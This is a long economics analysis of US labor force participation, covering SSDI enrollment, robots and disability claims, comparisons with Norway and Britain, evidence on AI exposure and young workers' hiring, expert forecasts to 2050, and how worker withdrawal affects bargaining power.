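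Bound's upper limit may be too low, because applying for SSDI might itself reduce a person's chances of working. A rejected applicant may stay out of work to appeal, and a long gap makes it harder to find a job. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) tested this by comparing applicants whose examiners worked at different speeds. Those who waited longer for a decision worked and earned less for years afterward, so rejected applicants would have worked more if SSDI had never existed.

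Bound's result also fits younger people less well. In *Trends in Employment and Earnings of Allowed and Rejected Applicants* (2011), von Wachter, Song and Manchester confirmed from administrative records that older rejected men rarely worked. But they found substantial employment among rejected men who were younger or had conditions such as back pain or mental illness. These groups had become a larger share of recipients since Bound's surveys.

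Maestas, Mullen and Strand found a better comparison in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013). Like Hyman's study of retraining, it uses the fact that some examiners are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient examiner approves 60 out of 100 applicants and a strict one approves 40 out of 100 similar applicants. Twenty people in each group are marginal, meaning their outcome depends on who reads the file. If 5.6 more people from the strict examiner's group than from the lenient examiner's are working two years later, benefits must have reduced employment among the marginal applicants by 5.6/20, or 28 percentage points.

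In the study, about 23% of applicants were on the margin of qualifying for benefits, and their employment would have been 28 percentage points higher had they not received them. The reduction in employment ranged from zero for people with the most severe impairments to about 50 points for those with the least severe.

The 28-point effect applies only to marginal applicants. If a third of current recipients had been marginal applicants, which is a generous assumption, SSDI would be keeping about 650,000 Americans out of work, or 0.4% of the labor force. Applying the effect to every recipient would wrongly raise that number to about 2 million. Denying benefits to marginal applicants would leave most of them with neither a job nor SSDI.

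Only about 1.4 million recipients are under 50, so SSDI can't account for most of the prime-age people outside the labor force. It plays a larger role among people in their late fifties and early sixties, who are also the most likely to leave the labor force after a layoff.

### The fall since 2014

The number of disabled workers on SSDI peaked at 8.95 million at the end of 2014 and had fallen by 22% by July 2026. The figures below come from the Social Security Administration's *Disabled worker beneficiary statistics by calendar year, quarter, and month* and *Social Security Disabled Worker Applications for Disability Benefits & Benefit Awards*, except the last count of recipients, which comes from the Congressional Research Service and is for January 2026.

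| Year | Applications (millions) | Awards (millions) | Disabled workers on SSDI at year end (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.94 | 1.05 | 8.20 |
| 2014 | 2.54 | 0.81 | 8.95 |
| 2019 | 2.02 | 0.72 | 8.38 |
| 2022 | 1.82 | 0.54 | 7.60 |
| 2025 | 1.93 | 0.67 | 7.10 |

Autor and Duggan predicted in 2003 that the rate of SSDI receipt would rise by another 40%. The rate among insured workers rose by 59% between 2001 and 2013 and then fell most of the way back. Adjusted for age and sex, the 2025 rate was 17% lower than in 2001 and slightly lower than in 1977.

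Deshpande and colleagues found that aging had, if anything, increased applications during the 2010s, although it might be expected to help explain the fall in enrollment because many baby boomers have moved from SSDI to retirement benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Trends in Social Security Disability Insurance Enrollment* mentions these transfers and the smaller generation behind the baby boomers. The NBER's *Accounting for the Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment* (2026), a summary of the study by Deshpande and colleagues, attributes between 57% and 69% of the decline in enrollment to fewer applications and between 19% and 31% to lower award rates.

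Applications fell mainly among men, especially younger men with low or middling skills. Better job opportunities for these men explain 57% of the overall drop. Many of those who no longer applied had moderate to severe health conditions and had worked recently. The actuaries also attribute part of the drop to wider access to health care and employers allowing more flexible work, whereas Deshpande and colleagues found that expanded access to Medicaid, better health and the closure of local Social Security offices explained relatively little.

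This decline supports the view that the availability of jobs affects disability claims, because claims fell when demand for less-skilled men recovered. It also refutes the simple claim that SSDI absorbs displaced workers. Recipients seldom return to work, but their number can fall within a few years if fewer people join than retire or die.

Job losses don't always lead to more disability applications or awards. Awards fell during the severe recession of 1981–82 because the government had tightened its reviews, and applications fell in the brief pandemic recession of 2020. More Americans were displaced in 2023–2025 than in the previous survey period, yet applications fell slightly from 2024 to 2025. The 2025 figures show no sign of displaced workers moving onto SSDI in unusual numbers, but people often wait months after becoming disabled before they apply, so the effect of recent layoffs might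 not be visible yet.

### Fewer applications where robots spread

*Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) finds that each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered annual SSDI applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents between 2004 and 2016. Few people would have predicted a decrease from the earlier research on robots and job loss. The paper uses confidential application records from 557 commuting zones and the same basic method as Acemoglu and Restrepo, with earlier robot adoption in Europe as the instrument.

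The average zone gained 2.3 robots per 1,000 workers, so its disability applications were about 19 per 100,000 lower than they would otherwise have been. Across all the zones, that is roughly 35,000 fewer applications a year, or about 2% of the number filed there in 2016. Altindag and colleagues estimate that each year's missing applications would have led to benefits and Medicare coverage worth $3.4 billion. This assumes that the missing applicants would have succeeded at the same rate as people who applied because of the Great Recession.

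Disability applications may fall because robots do the lifting and welding that injure people, or because robots help older workers stay employed. Among people aged 55 to 64, applications fell by 13 per 100,000 and the employment-to-population ratio rose by 0.28 percentage points for each additional robot per 1,000 workers. Fewer injuries would not easily explain why, within that age group, applications fell more among women (17 per 100,000) than among men (9 per 100,000, and not statistically significant), since men do more of the dangerous factory work.

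The result depends on the years chosen. Comparing 2004 with 2013 gives a small increase in applications, and the clear decrease appears only when the comparison ends in 2015 or later. Employment also changed direction, with losses early in the period and gains later. Altindag and colleagues use this shift to reconcile their findings with the job losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo found for 1990 to 2007.

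Most of the variation also comes from carmaking, which installed 81% of the new robots. The statistical method draws on 19 industries but provides only about as much information as if there were two. A recovery in car towns after 2009 could therefore look like an effect of robots. The estimate barely changed when Altindag and colleagues controlled for changes in local car employment, and car towns had shown no unusual trend in applications before 2004. These checks reduce the concern but don't remove it.

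The study counts applications per resident and doesn't follow individual workers, so some people who lost jobs to robots may still have ended up on SSDI. *Robots and Non-Participation in the United States* (Di Giacomo and Lerch, 2026) found that some did.

AI may not have the same effect as industrial robots. Robots mostly replace physical work, while AI can replace desk work, including jobs that people with bad backs or weak hearts can still do. If those jobs became scarce, more people might apply for disability benefits, though AI could also help some disabled people keep working.

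### Norway and Britain

The link between job loss and disability benefits is stronger in Norway. In *The Effect of Plant Downsizing on Disability Pension Utilization*, Rege, Telle and Votruba (2009) followed workers in plants that closed or shrank sharply between 1993 and 1998. By 1999 these workers were about a quarter more likely to be receiving a disability pension than similar workers in stable plants. Plant closures help isolate the effect of job loss because they affect healthy and unhealthy workers alike, whereas an employer making a few layoffs might choose the people who are often sick.

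*Disability in the Welfare State* (Bratsberg, Fevang and Røed, 2010) examines bankruptcies and estimates that losing a job more than doubled a Norwegian man's risk of entering permanent disability, and that displacement accounted for 28% of men's new claims. Maestas, Mullen and Strand attributed about 9% of new SSDI awards in the United States in 2008–2012 to the recession. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the Norwegian one also covers job losses in good years, but a higher share in Norway is to be expected. Norway replaces a sick worker's full pay, up to a ceiling, for up to a year and around two-thirds of it after that, so leaving work on health grounds costs a worker much less there than in the United States.

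About one in ten Norwegians aged 18 to 67 were receiving disability benefits in the mid-2020s, even though unemployment was low. *Sick of Robots* (Umblijs and Østbakken, 2025) found that Norwegian manufacturers' use of robots increased doctor-certified sick leave, with muscle and joint problems concentrated among blue-collar workers in routine jobs.

Britain has had two different increases in long-term sickness. After the coal mines closed in the 1980s and early 1990s, many former miners moved onto sickness benefits instead of unemployment benefits. In *Labour Market Adjustment in Areas of Chronic Industrial Decline* (1996), Beatty and Fothergill described this as the main reason local unemployment stayed lower than the job losses implied. The American coal counties followed the same pattern.

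The number of people aged 16 to 64 outside the British labor force because of long-term sickness rose from about 2.1 million before the pandemic to about 2.8 million in 2025, although low response rates to Britain's labor force survey make the exact size of the increase uncertain. Much of the rise came in 2021 and 2022, when employers had record numbers of vacancies, so a shortage of jobs is an unlikely cause. The Office for National Statistics found in 2022 that many of the newly long-term sick had already been outside the labor force for another reason. Worse mental health, long waits for treatment and the higher benefits available to people judged unfit for work are more likely causes.

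## Is AI pushing people out of the labor force?

Imports and robots pushed some people out of the labor force by eliminating jobs in particular places. AI could have the same effect without eliminating anyone's job, if it lowers what some people can earn so much that they no longer find work worthwhile.

Leukhina (2026), in *Why AI Advancements May Push Some Workers Out of the Labor Force*, uses a simple model of comparative advantage to describe how AI could have this effect. Economists often cite comparative advantage as a reason there will always be work for everyone. Even a person who is worse than others at every task can earn a living at the one where they lag least, because more productive people have better uses for their time. In Leukhina's model, AI complements skilled workers and makes them extremely productive across a broad range of activities. Other people can still find work,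 but the best wage on offer may be worth less to them than staying at home.

An invented example with two workers and two goods shows how this works.

| Output per day | Engineer before AI | Engineer with AI | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Meals | 10 | 80 | 8 |

Suppose people want equal numbers of chairs and meals. The engineer has to make some of each, so the price of a meal is the number of chairs the engineer gives up to cook it. Before AI, that price is 20/10 = 2 chairs. The helper cooks 8 meals a day, worth 16 chairs. A meal and a chair together cost 3 chairs, so the helper's daily pay buys 16/3 ≈ 5.3 pairs.

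With AI, the engineer gives up only 40/80 = half a chair to make a meal. The helper is still comparatively better at cooking and still makes 8 meals a day, which are now worth 4 chairs. A pair is worth 1.5 chairs, so a day's pay buys 2.7 pairs, half as many as before. If staying home is worth 3 pairs a day to the helper, perhaps because they have a child to look after, the helper leaves the labor force. Even without the helper, total output is about 27 pairs a day, up from 12 before AI.

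The helper's pay fell because AI improved the engineer's cooking more than the engineer's carpentry. If AI had quadrupled the engineer's output of both goods, a meal would still cost 2 chairs and the helper would earn as much as before. The helper's pay also has a floor: working alone, the helper could make 1.6 chairs and 1.6 meals a day, and no improvement in the engineer's productivity can push pay below that. So people leave the labor force for this reason only if AI is especially good at the work that less-skilled people do and staying home is worth more than the floor.

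Leukhina offers the model as a way to think about the long run, not as a forecast. Data from the first few years of AI adoption can't refute it, but they can show whether anything like the process it describes has begun.

### Exit among exposed workers

Researchers usually test this by scoring each occupation for AI exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up, and checking whether people in high-scoring occupations have become more likely to leave the labor force. In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag sorted workers into five groups by exposure and calculated the share of each group that was outside the labor force a year later. That share was lowest in the most exposed group and had been roughly flat since 2022.

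The low exit rate among the most exposed workers is weak evidence that AI isn't pushing them out, because they are better paid and better educated, and such people seldom leave the labor force anyway. The flat trend is stronger evidence, because their exit rate should have risen if AI had been driving them out. Highly exposed workers also became less likely to move to a less exposed occupation within a year. That chance began falling in 2019 and was still well below its 2018 level. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed.

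This test could miss the kind of exit in the example above, where AI helps the engineer and the helper leaves, because the person who loses the job may have a low exposure score. Eckhardt and Goldschlag describe a similar case, in which a firm uses AI to free up a skilled employee's time, gives that employee a less-skilled colleague's work, and lets the colleague go. They therefore also looked at whole industries and found that those with the most exposed workers had kept adding jobs since the pandemic.

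Older workers are a harder test because they are the most likely to leave the labor force after a layoff. Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, used the Current Population Survey, which interviews people for four months and then, after an eight-month break, for four more. He checked whether workers aged 55 and over who had a job in their fourth interview were working a year later. His data cover people first observed between January 2014 and April 2025, excluding those whose follow-up fell in the worst of the pandemic or whose year between interviews included the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

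Workers in exposed jobs already had longer careers before ChatGPT, so he measured how that difference changed afterward, controlling for education, pay and other characteristics. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, which is 18 points on a 100-point scale.

| Status a year later, workers 55 and over (percentage points) | Before ChatGPT | Change after ChatGPT |
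|---|---|---|
| Not working | −0.55 | +0.50 |
| Unemployed | −0.03 | +0.28 |
| Outside the labor force | −0.54 | +0.28 |
| Describes self as retired | +0.11 | +0.02 |

The increases in not working and in unemployment are statistically significant, but the increase in labor-force exit is not. The increases in unemployment and labor-force exit don't add up to the increase in not working because the statistical model is nonlinear. For a typical older computer programmer, the predicted chance of being out of work a year later rose from 8.7% to 11.1%. For a painter, whose job has little exposure to AI, it rose from 13.5% to 13.7%.

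Among exposed older workers, the estimated increases in unemployment and in labor force exit are the same size. But far more people of this age leave the labor force in a year than become unemployed, so an extra 0.28 points of exit is harder to tell apart from chance. The result is compatible with no rise in exit and also with one as large as the rise in unemployment, so it does not show that these workers became unemployed but stayed in the labor force. If exit did rise, few of the additional people called themselves retired. Workers can also become unemployed first and leave the labor force later. In earlier research, Munnell, Rutledge and Sanzenbacher (2019) found that losing a job often leads to early retirement.

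Another direct test, Ahn and Carollo's *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), covers workers of all ages. It measured how many people move each month between employment, unemployment and being outside the labor force. Workers with more AI exposure were less likely to leave the labor force, whether they started the month employed or unemployed. This again compares levels between workers more than it shows a change over time, and for unemployed people it relies heavily on estimated exposure scores, because many of them report no occupation. Ahn and Carollo also found that participation fell to a lower level after the pandemic among workers in the industries that adopt AI most, because fewer of those outside the labor force were coming back in. A change that began with the pandemic is weak evidence about AI, but it shows that participation can fall without a rise in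 the number of people leaving.

The national figures don't suggest mass withdrawal either, since most of the drop in prime-age participation in June 2026 reversed within three months.

### Fewer jobs for young people

AI is more clearly associated with hiring than with people leaving the labor force. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compared employment in November 2022 and June 2026.

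Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap among older workers, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%.

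Layoffs don't explain the gap, but hiring rates did diverge. The rate at which young workers left their employers fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the top fifth for AI exposure as in the bottom fifth. In California, however, Hyman and colleagues (2026) found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

Ahn and Carollo found a similar pattern among unemployed people of all ages. In occupations where AI could help with at least three-quarters of the tasks, such as programming and bookkeeping, the unemployment rate rose by 1.4 percentage points between late 2022 and May 2026, compared with about 0.4 points in the two least exposed groups. Most of the difference came from a fall in the job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who find work in a given month. Job losses rose only slightly more in the most exposed group than in the other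 groups.

A lower job-finding rate raises unemployment even if no one extra loses a job. If *s* is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find work, the unemployment rate settles at

*u* = *s* ÷ (*s* + *f*).

Suppose *s* is 0.7%, the average for workers with high exposure in industries that have adopted AI widely. Unemployment then settles at 2.8% if *f* is 24%, and at 3.7% if *f* falls to 18%. Ahn and Carollo estimated the lasting part of each rate separately and concluded that the unemployment rate the economy tends toward had risen by about 0.2 percentage points since late 2022, though this estimate is very uncertain. They also saw signs that hiring of exposed workers was recovering in the first half of 2026.

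The same fall in *f* also reduces the value of a month's search by a quarter, so some people who found searching barely worthwhile will stop. Weaker hiring could therefore lead more people to leave the labor force later, though there is little sign of this yet.

### Why non-entry is the greater risk

If employers mostly keep their current workers and hire fewer new ones, most people with jobs never have to decide whether to leave the labor force. That decision falls to people without jobs, many of them young people who have just left education. They are also well placed to put off looking for work. A 23-year-old with no work history usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so isn't bound by their job-search requirements, and parents may provide a bedroom and meals.

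*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by the Dallas Fed economists Atkinson and Yamco, uses the Current Population Survey to examine how young people move into and out of jobs, with occupations divided into thirds by AI exposure. Workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third were no more likely to become unemployed than before, and unemployed young people found exposed jobs at about the same rate as other groups found theirs. But fewer young people moved straight from outside the labor force into an exposed job, as students do when they start work the month after graduating.

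This finding doesn't show that young people are failing to join the labor force, though it is sometimes taken to mean that. Part of Atkinson and Yamco's evidence is the share of new entrants who find exposed work in their first month instead of becoming unemployed. That share fell by more than three percentage points from its peak in November 2023. Everyone in this calculation has already entered the labor force, and those who don't find work immediately are looking for it. A young person who doesn't get an exposed job might also take a different job or go back to college. Only someone who does neither and isn't looking for work has failed to join the labor force in the sense that matters here.

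Many of them seem to have taken other jobs. In the payroll data, the loss of exposed jobs on its own would have cut total employment among 22-to-25-year-olds by about 6%, but growth in less exposed jobs limited the fall to 1.9%. Payroll records can't show what happened to the rest, because they cover only people who have jobs.

Survey data suggest that most of the rest were looking for work. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (Rodgers and Kassens, St. Louis Fed, 2026) reported that unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds rose by 3.5 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, while their participation rate fell by only 0.35 points. Participation fell by 1.6 points among recent college graduates.

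Rodgers and Kassens also estimated how much of these changes was associated with growth in job postings that ask for AI skills. For recent graduates, that growth was associated with 1.7 points more unemployment but also 0.7 points more participation. If AI were discouraging graduates from looking for work, the growth should have been associated with less participation. This is only a rough test, since it measures employers' demand for people who can work with AI, not how much work AI has taken over. The decline in job openings of all kinds explained more of the graduates' difficulties than the growth in AI-skill postings did.

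The hiring evidence shows where AI would be likely to reduce participation, but not that it has done so on any scale. The effect on the national participation rate is unlikely to be large yet. Atkinson and Yamco found that the share of young workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 0.9 percentage points by September 2025. Young workers make up about 9% of the labor force, so this decline is equivalent to about 0.08% of the labor force. Even if all the workers it represents had left the labor force, the national participation rate would have fallen by only about 0.05 points. This may be an underestimate, because the payroll data show a larger and growing gap.

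Young people not entering the labor force would matter more over time than such small numbers suggest. Generations of men with low labor force participation when young have mostly not caught up as they aged, although many millennials did. If AI is keeping young people from entering, the damage may become clear only when today's 23-year-olds reach their thirties.

### Whether AI is the cause

Frank and colleagues (2026) found that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began to increase in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. AI chatbots therefore can't have started the increase. Companies had hired heavily in technology and other office work during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, so exposed jobs might have weakened even without AI.

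Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends had diverged earlier, particularly during the pandemic, when jobs exposed to AI did unusually well. But they note that by November 2022 these jobs were back at roughly their earlier position relative to other jobs. The later decline took them below it. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. The end of the pandemic boom can explain why the decline started, but it does not explain well why the decline lasted so long.

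Differences in education are a more serious problem for Brynjolfsson and colleagues' findings. In a version of their analysis that follows firms back to 2018, young people's employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates cuts the gap to 9 points. Adding controls for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates cuts it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. Another possibility is that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree, which favors the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

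The best evidence that AI plays some part comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether users have its chatbot Claude do a task for them or work on the task with them. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in having Claude do the task. Working on tasks with Claude had no such association, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher employment. Remote work and interest rates wouldn't easily produce that pattern. But Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that a similar decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs in Denmark wasn't strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were replacing young workers directly, one would expect the firms that use it to cut back most.

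All of these studies depend on exposure scores, which are crude. The most widely used one, which Eloundou and colleagues developed, sorts the tasks in an occupation by whether AI could halve the time they take:

exposure = (*A* + 0.5 × *B*) ÷ *N*,

where *A* is the number of tasks for which a chatbot alone would be enough, *B* is the number that would need additional software, and *N* is the total. An occupation with 20 tasks, of which 8 are in the first group and 8 in the second, scores (8 + 4)/20 = 0.6. That could describe a job that AI is about to eliminate, or one in which it makes people so productive that employers want more of them. The version that most of these studies use relies on the judgment of GPT-4, a model from 2023, so it may understate what AI can do now.

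Different scores also give different rankings. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's preferred score puts genetic counselors and financial examiners among the most exposed, while Sanzenbacher's puts web designers and programmers at the top. Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated their analysis with five scores and got broadly similar results, including for leaving the labor force. But with two of the five, unemployment rose 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more among exposed workers than among everyone else.

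Exposure scores have another limitation, especially for studying non-entry. Researchers can score people only by occupation, and someone who has never worked doesn't have one. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and last worked in a café counts as a café worker. Atkinson and Yamco therefore avoided sorting unemployed people by occupation. Ahn and Carollo gave people with no work history the average score of similar people with little work history. Studies that sort people by exposure will thus tend to miss those whom AI has kept from starting a career.

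The samples are also small once researchers divide them. The Current Population Survey covers around 100,000 people. About 62% of them are in the labor force, and about 4% of those are in Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group. That leaves roughly 2,500 people, of whom perhaps 100 are unemployed in a given month. If 24 of them find jobs one month and 18 the next, the job-finding rate drops by six percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of these studies average over twelve months, which helps but makes them slower to detect a sudden change. The payroll data are much larger, but they cover only firms that survived the whole period, overrepresent big employers and exposed occupations, and show a wider gap than national surveys do.

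### What forecasters expect by 2050

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with exceptional records of accuracy ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public what the US participation rate would be at the beginning of 2030 and of 2050. Respondents gave a middle estimate, a low figure that they thought the rate had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding.

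They did this first for the future they expected, and then assuming that AI would advance rapidly by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do but not how widely people use it, so respondents had to judge how much regulation or slow adoption would hold AI back.

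| Median forecast of participation in 2050 (%) | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they expect the future to go | 58.3 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 60.0 |
| If AI advances rapidly by 2030 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 57.7 |

The often-quoted 54% is the AI experts' median for a scenario that no group considered the most likely. Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average. Respondents answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and some might give a higher figure after the progress since then.

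An aging population will lower participation even without AI, so Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for rapid and slow AI progress. Participation falls from 62% to 59.2% with slow progress and to 55% with rapid progress, so they attribute 4.2 of the 7 points, or 60%, to AI. Among about 270 million adults, 4.2 points is 11 million people, which they round to 10 million "lost jobs", although the figure counts people missing from the labor force. Some of them might have chosen to leave because the country would be richer. The same economists expect national output in 2050 to be 25% higher in the rapid scenario than in the future they consider likely.

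Individual economists were very unsure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, gives a typical economist's 80% range for participation in the rapid scenario as 45.5% to 61%. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers into one distribution, which reflects both their individual uncertainty and their disagreements with each other. It runs from about 45% to 65%, with roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation falls below 45%. The upper end is higher than today's rate. Most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy rather than how fast AI would improve.

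The medians may also be unreliable. The Congressional Budget Office expects participation of about 62% in 2050. The economists' forecast is three points lower even if AI advances slowly, so they may have overestimated the effect of aging or had other causes of decline in mind. The difference between their scenarios is probably more reliable than the level of either. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this made the participation forecasts more extreme.

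Most of the economists (72%) supported retraining, their preferred remedy. They expected it to raise participation by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people, by 2030 if AI advanced rapidly. The trials of federal retraining programs give little reason to expect a gain nearly that large. The economists also predicted that a universal basic income would lower participation by two percentage points because some people could then afford not to work.

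## Bargaining with employers: when withdrawal weakens workers and when it strengthens them

Whether a large withdrawal from the labor force strengthens or weakens the bargaining power of those who stay depends on why people leave. If a basic income allowed some people to stop working, employers would have fewer workers to choose from and would probably have to pay the rest more. The same logic seems to apply to any large withdrawal, but it may not hold when people leave for other reasons.

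### Scarce workers and unwanted workers

Suppose employers in a town want 2,000 − 50*w* workers at an hourly wage of *w* dollars, and 50*w* people are willing to work at that wage. At $20 an hour, the two numbers are equal and 1,000 people have jobs. The table shows what happens if some people lose interest in working, or if employers lose interest in hiring.

| | Hourly wage | People employed | Combined hourly pay |
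|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| 200 fewer people are willing to work at any given wage | $22 | 900 | $19,800 |
| Employers want 400 fewer workers at any given wage | $16 | 800 | $12,800 |
| Employers want 400 fewer workers, but nobody can afford to leave | $12 | 1,000 | $12,000 |

When people choose to stop working, the wage rises by $2. When demand for labor falls, twice as many people stop working, but the wage drops by $4, from $20 to $16. Their leaving still helps those who stay, because if nobody could afford to quit, the wage would have to fall to $12 before employers would hire all 1,000. Demand-driven exit therefore softens the fall in pay but doesn't reverse it. The wage would return to $20 only if the workforce shrank to 600, and those 600 people would together earn $12,000 an hour, the same as all 1,000 would have earned at $12.

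Even that would fail if AI could do the same work for $16 an hour, because employers would have no reason to pay a person much more than $16, however few workers were left. Exit could still protect pay in other jobs. If displaced clerks retire instead of looking for work in shops, shop workers face less competition. During the China shock, by contrast, former factory workers looking for such jobs probably helped push down pay outside manufacturing.

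### What each side can fall back on

Supply and demand treats the wage as a market price. Many wages instead come out of a bargain between a worker and an employer who would both lose something by parting. Let *p* be the value of the worker's output, *N* the worker's outside option (what they would get without a deal), and φ the worker's share of the surplus, a number between 0 and 1. Then

wage = *N* + φ × (*p* − *N*).

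The surplus, *p* − *N*, is what the two sides gain by agreeing. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues averaged estimates of how much of a firm's extra productivity reaches its workers' pay, and got a φ of about 0.1. With a share this small, wages depend far more on workers' outside options than on their productivity. Suppose an accountant's work is worth $50 an hour and their outside option is worth $40. The formula gives a wage of $41. A $10 rise in the accountant's hourly productivity would raise that wage by $1, while a $10 fall in the outside option would lower it by $9.

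This version assumes that the employer gets nothing without a deal. If software could do the accountant's work for $44 an hour, hiring the accountant would be worth at most $44 an hour to the employer, and the wage would fall to $40.40. If the software cost $38 an hour, no wage would suit both sides and the job would disappear.

The accountant's outside option depends largely on the chance of a job at another firm. That option improves when other accountants choose to retire early, because rival firms bid more for those who remain. But if accountants leave because firms have stopped hiring, the option gets worse for everyone still employed, including people whose own jobs are safe for now.

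### After the Black Death

*Labor Markets After the Black Death* (Peters, 2010) estimates that the plague of 1346–1353 killed more than half of all Europeans. The plague left farmland intact, so workers became scarce. In western Europe, wages rose and serfdom declined, although England's Parliament tried in 1351 to hold pay at pre-plague levels. In much of eastern Europe, however, landlords bound peasants more tightly to their estates over the following centuries.

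The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that a scarcity of workers caused this "second serfdom", because landlords gain most from forced labor when free workers are expensive. The historian Robert Brenner objected that coercion had declined in western Europe, which had lost a comparable share of its people, as *Contagious Coercion* (2023) recounts.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which either outcome is possible. An employer spends money on what they call "guns", which covers guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts as well as actual weapons. A worker who refuses the employer's terms gets

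outside option − harm the employer can inflict.

If life in a nearby town is worth 10 to a peasant and the landlord can inflict harm worth 4 on anyone who runs away, the peasant will accept terms worth only 6.

Labor scarcity can increase or reduce coercion. When fewer people grow grain, its price rises, so each peasant's effort is worth more and coercion becomes more profitable. But scarcity also raises what peasants could earn elsewhere, which makes coercion less profitable. Coercion increases only if scarcity raises the price of output by more than it improves workers' outside options.

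In the model, better outside options reduce coercion, even though a landlord could respond to them with harsher threats. The landlord gets effort out of workers by paying them when the harvest is good. Threats reduce those payments, so they are most valuable when he demands a lot of effort and has to pay often. High effort is expensive to get from a worker with good alternatives, so the landlord demands less, pays less often, and gains less from threats.

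Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the east differed because western buyers wanted its grain and because its towns were few and weak, so peasants had nowhere better to go. Peters puts more weight on collusion among landlords. The two explanations are compatible, because landlords who agree not to hire each other's peasants remove another alternative. Evidence from plagues in the Baltics also supports the model, since labor scarcity increased coercion there, and increased it more where peasants lacked outside options.

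AI would do nearly the opposite of the plague, which removed workers but left their work to be done. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer who needs less effort has less reason to coerce anyone, so mass displacement need not bring back forced labor. The eastern European case is mainly a warning about workers choosing to leave the labor force, because employers who can't find enough workers may prefer changing the rules to raising pay. Today they might lobby for stricter benefit rules, for visas that tie a migrant to one employer, or for contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor.

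### Low-wage workers after 2020

*The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023) found that in the tight American labor market after the pandemic, pay at the bottom grew so much faster than pay at the top that it undid about a third of the increase in wage inequality since 1979. Hourly pay at the 10th percentile, below which a tenth of workers earn, rose by 7.8% after inflation from January 2020 to June 2023.

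Before the pandemic, higher minimum wages were narrowing the gap between low and middle pay, but only in states that set their own minimum above the federal one. After 2020, the gap also narrowed in the 21 states without a higher minimum, by slightly more than in the others. Inequality fell most in states with the tightest labor markets, and young workers without a college education gained the most.

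Changing employers accounted for all of the reduction in inequality. Finding and starting a new job takes time and money and carries some risk, so an employer can pay less than a competitor without losing all its workers at once. When vacancies are plentiful, changing jobs becomes easier and low-paying employers lose staff faster. Among young workers without college education, quitting became more sensitive to low pay, as this explanation predicts.

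Rising demand for workers or falling supply can tighten a labor market. Both probably did in 2021, when prime-age participation had not yet recovered from the pandemic, as it had by 2024. If low-wage workers' leverage had come mainly from the absence of other workers, their relative gains should have faded as people came back. Dube found in *The Wage Compression that Persisted* that most of the gains remained in November 2025. Strong demand better explains why pay at the bottom and participation rose together.

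Low-wage workers lost bargaining power when hiring weakened. Dube found little growth in real pay at the 10th percentile during 2025, and the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), in *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*, attributed the stall to a softening labor market. The weakness in pay may have started earlier, since O'Trakoun (2026), in *Rising Inequality at the Bottom*, found that weekly earnings had grown more slowly for the bottom tenth than for the median worker since 2023. This need not contradict Dube, because weekly earnings depend on hours as well as hourly pay.

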